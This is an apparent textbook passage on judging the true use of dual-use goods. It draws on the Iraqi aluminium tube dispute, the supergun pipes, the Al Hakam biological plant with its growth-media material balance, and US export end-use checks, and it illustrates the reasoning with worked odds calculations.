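In 2000 Iraq's military industry set out to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, traced the order from a trader in Baghdad to a trading company in Jordan, an Australian dealer and finally a Chinese mill. The price was about $15 a tube. By May 2001 the mill had made only about 2,000 tubes. It shipped them from Hong Kong that month, and the Jordanian government seized the container.

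The buyer wanted tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong and hard alloy. They were to be 900 mm long, with an outer diameter of 81 mm, an inner diameter of 74.4 mm and walls 3.3 mm thick, and anodised to give them a protective oxide coating. International nuclear export controls cover tubes of this alloy family if they are more than 75 mm across, because they could be used as centrifuge rotors. A rotor is a thin-walled cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. United Nations sanctions also barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose outside UN supervision.

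The declared purpose was false. When the Australian dealer asked about end use, the Jordanian company's owner replied that a firm in Canada would machine the tubes into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the Canadian firm, signed by a Bob Abraham, said the same. Albright telephoned Abraham in 2003 and reached the owner of the Jordanian company. The lie would have been good reason to stop the sale for anyone who caught it, but it did not reveal which use the buyer was hiding.

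### How four agencies read the tubes

The CIA told policymakers in April 2001 that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. Its case came largely from one analyst, a former member of the American centrifuge programme whom the press later called Joe. The alloy was strong enough for a rotor, the diameter was close to that of a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe had described in the 1950s, and the size of the order suggested mass production. The agency also said that the tolerances (the permitted deviations from each dimension) were far tighter than a rocket would need.

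That last claim carried more weight because it had the support of the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the government's experts on conventional ground weapons. An NGIC analyst helped write *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), a military intelligence digest which warned that Iraq "could use" the tubes for rotors. It also called them poor choices for rocket motors, because their walls were about twice as thick as those of known small rockets. By September 2002, NGIC considered their use in rockets "highly unlikely".

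The Department of Energy, which was responsible for American centrifuge development, disagreed in its first assessment, issued a day after the CIA's. The department's analysts accepted that the tubes could be made into rotors but thought another use more likely, perhaps conventional weapons, although they knew of none in Iraq that matched exactly. Four weeks later they had found a match in the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraqi engineers had copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket called the Medusa. Iraq had previously bought similar tubes for the Nasser's motors.

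The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had this in its own records. Iraq declared 160,000 such tubes after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors found more than 66,000 still in stock in 1996. The table compares the new order with those rocket tubes and with three centrifuge designs. The Zippe column shows the version of that design closest to the tubes. The Beams machine was an American design from the 1940s. Iraq built an oil-bearing centrifuge derived from it but abandoned the approach in 1989.

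| | Order of 2001 | Iraq's earlier rocket tubes | Zippe rotor | Beams rotor | Iraq's oil-bearing rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (mm) | 900 | 900 | 332 | about 900 | 651 |
| Outer diameter (mm) | 81 | 81 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 96 |
| Inner diameter (mm) | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 69.85 | 84 |
| Wall (mm) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 3.175 | 6 |
| Aluminium alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | 2000 series | duralumin | duralumin |

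The rocket matches on every line, while each centrifuge matches on at most two. The CIA's version of this comparison left out the rocket and listed the Zippe rotor's wall as 2.8 mm thick. Zippe contradicted that figure when Department of Energy analysts asked him about it.

Levi (2004), in *Technical Difficulties*, also identifies a logical fault. Analysts matched the diameter to Zippe's design and the length and wall thickness to Beams's, then treated the two partial matches as one good match. Levi compares this to finding a creature with the weight of a child and the height of an adult and concluding that it must be human. When Department of Energy analysts asked which centrifuge Iraq was supposed to be building, the CIA could not tell them.

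Albright describes the same habit at a meeting in Vienna in July 2001. Joe had argued that the tube, cut to length, had about the same mass as a Zippe rotor. Energy Department experts pointed out that he had forgotten the end caps and an internal baffle, which made the assembled rotor too heavy. Joe then added them and thinned the wall from 3.3 mm to 1 mm to bring the mass back down. Critics came to think that the CIA had designed a centrifuge around the tubes instead of inferring their use from their features. Albright argued publicly on the critics' side, and many of the people he quotes are anonymous, so his account of motives and meetings deserves some caution, though the dimensions don't depend on it.

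### Tolerances, coating and price

The tubes' dimensions counted against the CIA's case, so the agency relied increasingly on their quality. It argued that such precision seemed strange for something that would blow up. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, made this argument to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and added that successive batches had been made to higher and higher specifications.

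The argument had a flaw that was visible without secret information. To make a Zippe-type rotor, Iraq would have had to machine the tube wall down to about a third of its thickness. This would have removed the carefully finished surface and the coating, so a centrifuge builder had little reason to pay for either. A rocket builder would use most of the tube as delivered. The Department of Energy also found the tolerances two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminium rotor.

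NGIC had judged the tolerances by comparing them with those of American rockets, whose tubes are about 70 mm across. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, and they did not know the tolerances of the Medusa either. NGIC's chart listed only a handful of figures for the American Mark 66 rocket, whose full specification had 25 pages of tolerances. The Department of Energy concluded that the American tubes were the more precisely made. Those tubes were also made of 7075-T6, the alloy that supposedly pointed to a centrifuge.

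Other features had ordinary explanations too. The Department of Energy's note *Iraq* (13 September 2002) points out that bare aluminium already resists the uranium gas in a centrifuge, whereas rocket makers routinely anodise their tubes. It makes a similar point about the pressure tests that Iraq wanted. Makers test rocket motors this way because the motors have to withstand pressure from inside, but the stress on a rotor comes from spinning, so engineers would normally test it by spinning it.

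The CIA also thought $17.50, the highest price Iraq had apparently agreed to, showed a special national interest, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. As for secrecy, Iraqi buyers faxed the exact dimensions to foreign firms, and one request for bids appeared on an aluminium industry website. The buyers used front companies, but Iraq also did so for everyday goods it was allowed to import.

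### The underestimate before 1991

The CIA's certainty came after American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, because they had seen no sign of a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a very large one pursuing several methods of enrichment at once. Iraq later said it had planned to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991. It had concealed nearly all of the programme and continued to mislead inspectors for years.

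By 2002 analysts openly worried about being surprised again, as they had been in 1991, and according to Albright, some at the CIA believed that the Department of Energy was repeating its old mistake. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, NGIC called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA agreed, and it attributed the shortage of other evidence partly to Iraqi skill at hiding things. Evidence for rockets was therefore treated as evidence of deception, and so of centrifuges. This reasoning explained away the lack of support for the centrifuge theory, much as some theories about the Roman dodecahedra explain away their own.

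A CIA officer suggested finding the exact specifications of the Medusa, which could have tested the rocket explanation directly. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 on the ground that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Joe later said he had twice tried to get information on the Medusa from a foreign government and received none.

Rockets would have been a poor cover story for the tubes, because the sanctions banned importing them for rockets too, and the buyer's papers referred to car parts. Iraq had also bought the first 160,000 tubes in the 1980s and had declared their use in rockets by 1996, years before anyone questioned the new order. Still, the cover-story theory had to be considered, since Iraq had lied on a large scale before.

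In October 2002 the agencies had to agree on a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the President and Congress. Most of them supported the CIA, including several with no expertise in centrifuges. The Energy and State Departments dissented on the tubes, which the Energy Department's engineers had assessed correctly. But the Energy Department still joined the majority in wrongly concluding that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It cited orders for magnets and balancing machines, and reports of a uranium purchase in Niger. The Niger reports turned out to rest on forged documents, and nobody had evidence that the magnets were for nuclear work. One of the department's analysts later admitted that the department had not wanted to say, before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

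### What inspectors found in Iraq

When the IAEA returned to Iraq at the end of 2002, its inspectors could look for the use plan behind the tubes in orders, minutes, machines and people. They found a working rocket factory that had 13,000 finished rockets and was making about 50 a day, or roughly 10,000 a year. The old tubes had no protective coating, and years of outdoor storage had ruined most of them. Albright reports that Iraq salvaged fewer than 20,000 of the original 160,000 and had about 7,000 good ones left. The new order would have supplied the factory for about six years, and the anodising would have protected the tubes in storage.

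The inspectors also found the engineer who had set the tolerances. A rocket had stuck in its launcher during a test and exploded, and the rockets often missed their targets. Iraq already had the other parts and did not want to redesign the weapon, so the engineer, who was not responsible for the cost, demanded straighter and more uniform tubes. IAEA staff matched the engineer's requests to the ministry against the specifications then sent to suppliers. The tolerance on wall thickness was ten times tighter than in the 1980s in the first order but only five times tighter in later orders, so the specifications had not risen steadily, contrary to what Powell had implied.

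On 7 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons, later concluded in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) that the 81 mm rocket best explained the tubes. It found no programme to develop a rotor of that diameter. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 mm across, a better width for a centrifuge, and was using them in work on the rockets.

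Some facts still did not fit the rocket explanation well. Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while continuing to seek better ones abroad, which suggests that it could have managed without the tight tolerances. The Survey Group attributed this largely to inefficiency and to engineers' fear of a demanding minister. That explanation is somewhat convenient, but far more facts conflicted with the centrifuge theory, and the search found nothing to support it.

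### Working the odds

The odds rule used earlier for red flags can also compare two rival explanations. Let C be "the tubes are for centrifuges" and R be "the tubes are for rockets". Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of C against R by the probability of that evidence if C is true, divided by its probability if R is true.

Suppose an analyst who remembers 1991 starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the tubes are for centrifuges, a probability of 20 per cent. The analyst then considers the tubes in three ways. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that there are only two possible explanations.

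| Evidence | Probability if C | Probability if R | Odds of C afterwards | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tubes could become rotors | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 to 4 | 24% |
| Full specification, with R as Iraq's own 81 mm rocket | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 to 40 | 2.4% |
| Full specification, with R as an American type of rocket | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 to 4 | 71% |

The finding that the tubes could become rotors raises the probability that they were meant for centrifuges only from 20 to 24 per cent. Anyone ordering tubes for centrifuges would make sure that they could serve as rotors, but most tubes for this rocket could do so too, because the rocket needs a strong alloy in a similar width. A part's suitability for one use is strong evidence of that use only when parts made for the rival use are seldom suitable for it. If only one rocket tube in ten could have become a rotor, the same finding would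 have multiplied the odds by ten.

The CIA's spin tests of the tubes were weak evidence of their intended use, because even a perfect result would have confirmed only what every agency already accepted, that suitably modified tubes could work in a centrifuge. CIA contractors ran 31 tests at up to 100,100 revolutions per minute, and the Department of Energy had no part in them. Asked why, the CIA's centrifuge expert replied, as Levi quotes, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". One sample ran at the necessary 90,000 revolutions per minute for 65 minutes without visible damage, and three that went faster became deformed. The CIA reported that the tubes were strong enough, but the Department of Energy objected that a rotor has to run for years.

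The full specification shifts the odds much further, provided that the analyst compares it with the right rocket. If an order for the Nasser 81 is ten times likelier to carry that specification than an order for centrifuges, odds of 1 to 4 in favour of centrifuges become 1 to 40. An exact match in alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness probably justifies a factor higher than ten. The lesson of 1991 might justify a more suspicious starting point, but even an analyst who began at 4 to 1 in favour of centrifuges would end at 4 to 10, or about 29 per cent. Iraq's past deception is a reason to change the starting odds, but it has no bearing on the wall thickness a rocket engineer would want.

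Only the rocket differs in the last row; the tubes, starting odds and centrifuge are the same. An analyst who knows only American rockets sees walls that are far too thick and reasonably concludes that a rocket is a bad explanation for the tubes. That was roughly NGIC's position. Its reasoning about the rockets it knew might have been sound, but it had compared the tubes with the wrong rockets.

### Gun barrels ordered as pipes

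Inspectors can also miss a part's real use if they don't consider it among the alternatives. In April 1990 British customs officers at Teesport seized eight steel tubes bound for Iraq. The order described them as pipes for a petrochemical plant, but they were sections of the barrel, with a bore of one metre, for a "supergun" that the Canadian artillery designer Gerald Bull was building for Iraq. The manufacturer, Sheffield Forgemasters, had already delivered 44 others.

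Another British firm, the Midlands forging company Walter Somers, had an order for tubes with a bore of 350 mm, and its managers doubted that the specification was right for pipes. The tubes later proved to be for a smaller version of the gun. In 1988 a Conservative member of parliament, Hal Miller, took the managers' doubts to the Ministry of Defence, the Department of Trade and Industry and an intelligence agency. By Miller's account, the firm offered to cancel the contract or to help officials trace where the tubes went. The trade department told the manufacturers that they needed no licence, and the work continued. After the seizure, ministers said that the government had learned only shortly beforehand that the tubes were for a gun.

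The managers had evidence that the declared purpose explained the tubes badly, but nobody seems to have proposed a better explanation in time. A gun was not an obvious one, because armies did not use guns with barrels bolted together from flanged sections, and engineers expect flanges on pipes. But the walls of the large gun thinned from the breech to the muzzle, which makes sense in a barrel but would be odd in a pipeline carrying fluid at a constant pressure. Someone had to consider the tubes as a set to see this.

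A specification can therefore show that a declared use fits badly even when the analyst doesn't know the real use. In April 1990, such a mismatch would have justified holding the shipment, but it could not have shown that the parts were for a gun. In April 2001, Department of Energy analysts similarly doubted the centrifuge explanation but had no precise alternative. They kept searching records of Iraq's earlier purchases and found the rocket within a month.

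## What a whole plant and its supplies can reveal

A plant's owner has more to explain than the buyer of a single tube, because the plant's deliveries, products, buildings, guards, staff and waste must all fit the same declared purpose. If acid-proof pumps really went to a fertiliser works, lorries deliver phosphate rock and acid, wholesalers buy the product, the chemists can talk about fertiliser, and the waste heap contains the waste from making it. An inspector at a working plant can watch people carry out much of what Houkes and Vermaas call the use plan.

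Legitimate plants have oddities too, so a single misfit means little. Suppose an inspector checks six features, and each has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the declared purpose in a legitimate plant but a 50 per cent chance in a disguised weapons plant (the figures are invented). If the features are independent, about 47 per cent of legitimate plants will have at least one misfit. Only 1.6 per cent will have three or more, compared with 66 per cent of weapons plants, so finding three or more multiplies the odds of a weapons purpose by about 41. The true factor would be smaller, because one fact can produce several misfits. An army-owned plant, for example, may have guards, bunkers and secrecy whatever it makes.

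### The material balance

Inspectors can also do a sum. A material balance compares what enters a plant with what its declared output, stocks and waste can account for:

inputs = declared output + stocks + waste + unexplained remainder

Every term has to be in the same unit, so the inspector converts the output into the amount of input needed to make it. "Stocks" means the change in the amount stored. Suppose a fertiliser works takes in 1,000 tonnes of acid in a year. The fertiliser it declares would have used 880 tonnes, its tanks hold 60 tonnes more than a year earlier, and 40 tonnes went out with the waste. Then 1,000 = 880 + 60 + 40 + 20, where the last 20 tonnes are unexplained.

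Whether the missing 20 tonnes of acid matters depends on how accurately the other quantities can be measured. If the likely errors in the four known terms are 10, 18, 3 and 8 tonnes, and they are independent, the error in the remainder is √(10² + 18² + 3² + 8²), or about 22 tonnes. Measurement error alone could then explain the gap. At a works one-tenth the size, with the same percentage errors, the combined error would be about 2 tonnes, too small to explain a 20-tonne gap. The method is therefore weakest at large plants, where a tiny share of the material might be enough for a weapon.

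An owner who keeps all the books can also hide the remainder by overstating the output or the waste, so at least one term has to come from records that the owner can't alter. A remainder doesn't show why material is unaccounted for. The material may have gone into a weapon, thieves may have taken it, or a clerk may have miscounted.

### A feed plant in the desert

Iraq built Al Hakam between March and December 1988, at a remote site about 60 km south-west of Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its biological facilities to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In May 1991, Iraq described Al Hakam as a legitimate site that would one day make vaccines or single-cell protein, a protein from yeast or bacteria that farmers can mix into animal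 feed. By September, Iraq declared only feed production there.

The intelligence that governments gave inspectors did not name Al Hakam as a suspect site, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the body that succeeded UNSCOM. None of the sites the inspectors visited because of this intelligence turned out to be part of the biological programme. During the war, coalition aircraft had bombed a baby milk factory on suspicion but had not bombed Al Hakam.

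The inspectors who first visited in September 1991 were suspicious anyway. They saw air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings, areas set far apart and equipment from other sites, and they found the economic case for the declared product weak. They thought Iraq might have planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme. But Iraq had cleaned its biological sites before any inspector arrived, and the one outside laboratory that analysed samples from the equipment found no trace of warfare agents. UNSCOM made only one limited inspection there in 1992 and another in 1993.

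By 1995 the list of misfits was longer. The United Nations (1995) described many of them in a report that April, and UNMOVIC's much fuller history, *The Biological Weapons Programme*, adds others.

| Feature | What one would expect of a feed plant | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Location and layout | A compact site near raw materials or farms | Three separate areas within 3 by 6 km of desert, with raw materials arriving by lorry |
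| Management | The Ministry of Agriculture or a feed company | The military industry |
| Planned output | A useful share of the 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year that Iraq said it needed | About 500 tonnes a year |
| Animal house | Ordinary ventilation | Costly filters on the air going in and out |
| Nutrients in store | Those that feed production uses | Over 400 kg of a kind unsuited to it |
| Publicity | Announcements of a major civilian project | None, and no visits by foreign contractors |
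| Purchase papers | The plant's own name and address | A certificate for a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that named another site and organisation |

The planned output would have met at most 0.25 per cent of the stated need, and Iraq had no definite plans for a larger plant. Some of the other features may have had innocent explanations. Iraq said that the filters prevented the spread of animal disease. The inspectors doubted this because animals kept only for feeding would not need such protection. A potential supplier had also told them that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories, which Iraq denied. When the inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, Iraq said that page of the drawings was lost.

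The false certificate is probably the hardest item to explain if the purpose was animal feed. But like the car-parts story about the aluminium tubes, it revealed a lie without showing the real use.

Another kind of clue was Al Hakam's apparent lack of concern about its other declared product, a bacterial pesticide. UNMOVIC reports that in July 1995 samples killed fewer than a quarter of the insect larvae in a test. The researcher who ran the tests never visited the plant, its staff never visited him, and he did not follow up the poor results. Farmers also disliked the powder. A business that depended on pesticide sales would presumably have worried about these problems. But UNMOVIC also considers it possible that the bacteria lost their potency during production, and bad management could explain the rest.

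### The inspection of April 1994

Partway through this investigation, one team of inspectors apparently ruled out the right answer. The team began work in Baghdad on 8 April 1994 (United Nations, 1994). According to *Saddam's Secrets*, by the former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan (1999), the team concluded in its internal report that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because the plant lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous microbes away from staff and surroundings. The team also cleared three vaccine plants and judged that UNSCOM now knew everything of substance about Iraq's biological work, though it recommended further monitoring of the sites. Trevan writes that the report infuriated some members of the team and UNSCOM's own analysts.

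Trevan was close to these quarrels and recalls them from one side. But UNMOVIC confirms the central point without singling out a team. Inspectors assumed that the very low containment at Al Hakam ruled out work with dangerous microbes, based on the practices and standards they knew as biological weapons experts. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

The assumption that a weapons plant needs containment was true of the plants these experts would have built, but not necessarily of Iraq's. The American analysts who compared Iraq's tubes with American rockets made much the same mistake. Suppose the experts had allowed a one-in-five chance that Iraq would make weapons without containment, if it made them at all, and had been certain that a feed plant would lack it. The missing barriers would then have divided the odds of a weapons purpose by five. That is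 a substantial reduction, but it would have left the case open, especially when so many other features did not fit a feed plant.

A year later UNSCOM cited costly air filters as a reason for suspicion. The filters were on the animal house, so the two judgements probably concerned different buildings, but safety equipment had now counted both for and against the same site. UNMOVIC's remedy is to send specialists in the declared industry alongside the weapons experts. A specialist in single-cell protein could have judged whether Al Hakam's design, equipment, staffing and budget suited a feed plant.

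The 1994 team may also have been right about how Al Hakam was being used that April. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed its biological weapons work after 1991, and the site did make some feed and pesticide in those years, so its end use may well have been the declared one. But the team's reported conclusion was about capability, and Al Hakam had already made weapons agents with the protection it had.

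### Seventeen missing tonnes

UNSCOM changed its approach in the autumn of 1994. In a thorough review of the biological file, described by the British Iraq Inquiry, it tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. The result strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam. In December it asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA, citing a newspaper's account from intelligence experts, reported that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s.

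Iraq acknowledged that one of its import agencies had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. The inspectors could find about 22 tonnes, still in store. The balance was therefore

39 tonnes imported = 22 tonnes in store + 17 tonnes unexplained

A gap of 44 per cent is too large to be a weighing error. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives different totals, with 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing. Its import figure covers everything before 1991, and UNSCOM knew of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which may explain the difference.

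Iraq said the import agency had been buying growth media for hospital laboratories, which use them to diagnose infections, and had ordered far too much in a one-time mistake. The United Nations report compares this claim with how hospitals use the material.

Iraq declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would last at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the material for only four or five. Hospitals could have used about one tonne before the guarantee ran out. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so diagnostic laboratories normally get packages of 1 kg or less, but these came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The Ministry of Health also kept buying small packages through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other agency had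 bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. The later purchases, again in large packages, made it even less believable that the order was a single mistake.

Iraq also claimed that officials had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed the material after the war, along with all records of its delivery and use. By its account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, where rioters could not have destroyed it. Iraq produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the material, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

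The riot story explained away the missing evidence, but inspectors could check one of its implications. Hospitals that had lost their supplies would presumably have needed more. Iraq still had 22 tonnes, much of it in good condition, yet it had made no attempt to resupply the hospitals.

The report cautiously concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items for banned purposes and had used part of them to make biological weapons agents. The balance alone proved only that Iraq had used or hidden a large quantity of nutrients without declaring it. The drums suggested large-scale production, which could have taken place at Al Hakam.

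### The admissions of 1995

Besides the evidence, sanctions also put pressure on Iraq. At the end of May 1995 its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq was cooperating only to have sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from that June records his offer to deal with the biological question later in the month if the inspectors first closed the other files.

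On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted in an oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had made large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. It firmly denied having put them into weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from that October, reports that inspectors strongly suspected Iraq of adjusting its production and growth media figures in the written draft to account for the missing tonnes. Once Iraq knew what the inspectors were calculating, it could choose figures that gave the expected result.

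Iraq disclosed the rest after General Hussein Kamel, who had directed its weapons programmes for long periods, defected to Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later it withdrew the declaration it had just submitted. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and it named further sites. It also admitted that single-cell protein had been a cover story, meant to hide the programme and save Al Hakam's buildings and know-how. In 1996 Iraq destroyed the complex under UN supervision.

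UNMOVIC credits the July admission to pressure from inspectors who were investigating the growth media, among other things. Aziz's remarks suggest that Iraq also considered what it would gain by confessing. The two accounts are compatible, since Iraq could not explain the missing tonnes and the sanctions gave it a reason to confess. The material balance did not reveal the filled bombs.

### Why the method worked in Iraq

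The case depended first on records outside Iraq. Iraq had kept foreign contractors away from Al Hakam and had bought equipment in the names of other organisations, but it could not control a British company's sales files. Foreign governments had also limited what Iraq could buy by refusing export licences for large fermenters.

The inspectors could also keep coming back. A May 1991 agreement gave them the right to go anywhere without notice, copy records, take samples and interview people. Between April and October 1995 the biological monitoring team made over 150 site visits, more than 20 of them to Al Hakam, and cameras monitored the plant between visits. Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran this monitoring, considers unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors the most powerful tool, especially when a team lives in the country. She has a stake in that judgement, but the record from 1992 and 1993,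 when inspectors made one short visit a year, supports it.

Repeated questioning made a false account harder to maintain, and it exposed a contradiction that a single interview would not have revealed. Iraq said that it had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak, its declared biological research site, before the wartime bombing and had lost none of it. It later told the inspectors that the bombing had destroyed four filling machines there.

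Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to comply, because the Security Council would lift them only after Iraq had accounted for its programmes. In August 1998, Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof by demanding that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. In *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, Türk and van Walsum (1999) sent the Security Council UNSCOM's reply, in which UNSCOM warned that shifting the burden would make serious error likely because Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

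Even with these advantages, the inspectors took four years to get the first admission. In the same letter, UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during that time, and that it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value in its earlier favourable findings. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not produce a full material balance for the biological programme, because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons, materials and paperwork, and much of what it later declared was estimated or recalled from memory.

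### Two harder kinds of plant

A plant that makes its own inputs leaves no outside record of them like the one the growth-media case relied on. The Iraq Survey Group found that in the 1990s Iraq had worked on producing its own growth media to get around the sanctions, though there was no direct evidence that it used these media to make anthrax.

Inspectors can respond by widening the boundary to include whatever supplies the plant, and balancing the raw materials instead. But raw materials are usually more common than the finished input, so the measurement error grows. Suppose a country uses 50,000 tonnes a year of an ordinary farm product from which it could make the nutrient, and inspectors can measure this to within 1 per cent, or 500 tonnes. Even if each missing tonne of nutrient in Iraq had taken ten tonnes of the farm product, the total would be 170 tonnes, too little to detect within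 that error. A plant that buys its supplies in sealed drums from three foreign firms is much easier to audit.

The other difficulty is that the declared business may itself need dual-use equipment. Al Dawrah, near Baghdad, was a real foot-and-mouth vaccine plant built by a foreign company. In late 1990 Iraq used it to make botulinum toxin. Inspectors who visited from September 1991 recognised that the plant could do such work, but they judged it legitimate because its original design was unchanged, and they took few samples. In August 1995 Iraq admitted making the toxin there, and making another agent at Al Fudaliyah, a civilian research centre that the inspectors had not suspected either.

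The inspectors thus suspected the plant that Iraq had built for weapons, but cleared or overlooked the two that had been built for other purposes and later used for weapons. At Al Hakam, the needs of weapons production had shaped the walls, the filters and the distances between buildings. Al Dawrah's design reflected its builders' intention to make vaccine, so it was no longer a guide to how later managers used the plant.

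People who worked at the plant might have told inspectors more. The Iraq Survey Group later spoke to an assistant manager, who recalled that the military industry had closed off part of the plant from July 1990 to July 1991, and that a smell of peptone, an ingredient of growth media, came from it two or three times a week. A former member of the weapons programme said that Iraq had used peptone it had declared lost to make undeclared anthrax there and at Al Hakam. Inspectors could never verify the quantities.

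A material balance at such a plant can close even if the managers record a harmful batch as vaccine. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the declared output, by comparing the doses recorded with the doses that reached farmers. According to UNMOVIC, vaccine production stopped when toxin production began, so deliveries should have fallen late in 1990. Veterinary records might have shown the drop, although a country under embargo and close to war could have given many innocent reasons for it.

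Even that comparison is not enough if the declared product is itself dangerous, as some pesticides are. Every tonne may be accounted for, and the plant may be making exactly what its owner says, but the product's use depends on the customer. To learn that use, an inspector has to trace the product after it leaves the plant.

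## Checking use after delivery

Officials trace goods to the customer through end-use checks, which are visits to a foreign recipient before or after shipment. Before a sale, they can judge the buyer's plan mostly from documents, but after delivery there should be installed equipment, such as pumps, to inspect.

A visit can establish, in increasing order of difficulty, that the recipient exists, that the item is present, and that the recipient uses it as declared. An officer visiting the 40 acid-proof pumps can confirm within minutes that a fertiliser works stands at the address on the licence. Counting the pumps and reading their serial numbers might take a morning, but the officer would see only how the pumps are used that morning. To learn what they do for the rest of the year, the officer would need to examine records and waste and question staff. Inspectors at Al Hakam could do all of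 this and still took four years to establish what the plant was used for.

### The five stages of a check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS carries out a check:

1. Targeting: a specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, recipients or destinations, and proposes checks for approval.
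2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and whoever will make the visit arranges it with the embassy.
3. Inspection: an export control officer posted abroad, or a team of agents from the United States, goes to the shipment's final destination, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. Documentation: the specialist has five days to record the results, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
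5. Follow-up: after a bad result, the specialist puts the parties on an internal watch list, so that their later licence applications get closer screening. The specialist may also have to open an investigative lead or nominate the company for the Unverified List, which brings tighter restrictions on American exports to it.

Each check receives one of three ratings. It is favourable if the recipient is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the export rules. It is unfavourable if there are signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion (the item going to an undeclared user, place or use). It is unverified if the officer could not complete it, for example because the company refused to cooperate or could not be found, or because nobody could establish what had happened to the item.

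An officer who gives a favourable rating is therefore asserting that the recipient exists, has the item and uses it properly. An unverified rating often means that the officer never reached the item. The second stage also weakens the third, because a dishonest recipient who knows a visit is coming has time to borrow the pumps back or start up an idle fertiliser line for the day. The inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, had the right to arrive without warning.

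BIS had 11 officers abroad in 2022 and 2023, and large areas had none. *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 26 of the 36 countries with a high risk of diversion or misuse were outside any officer's area. BIS sends agents from the United States to such places for about two weeks at a time. These agents know how to investigate but are likely to be unfamiliar with local trade.

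If no agents are available, BIS asks diplomats to do the checks, including the Commerce Department's trade promoters. Trade promoters carried out 14 firearms checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023. In 11 of the 14, the promoter who did or helped with the check also had the job of recruiting local firms for an American gun show. Two of the firms became delegates to the show while the promoter was still completing the check. These checks made up only about 5 per cent of firearms checks, but most took place before BIS had granted a licence, when a bad result could have stopped the sale.

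### How many shipments get a check

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Nearly all took place after shipment, and officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the total.

BIS selects few exports to China for these visits. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), American firms made 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 through 2024. BIS selected 642 of them, or about one in 14,600, for a check after shipment. The yearly number ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

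BIS objects to comparisons of this kind. It says that most American exports are outside its authority or, like farm produce, too harmless to need a visit. The objection is reasonable, but BIS has not said how many shipments need one. It rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out a suitable number of checks, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

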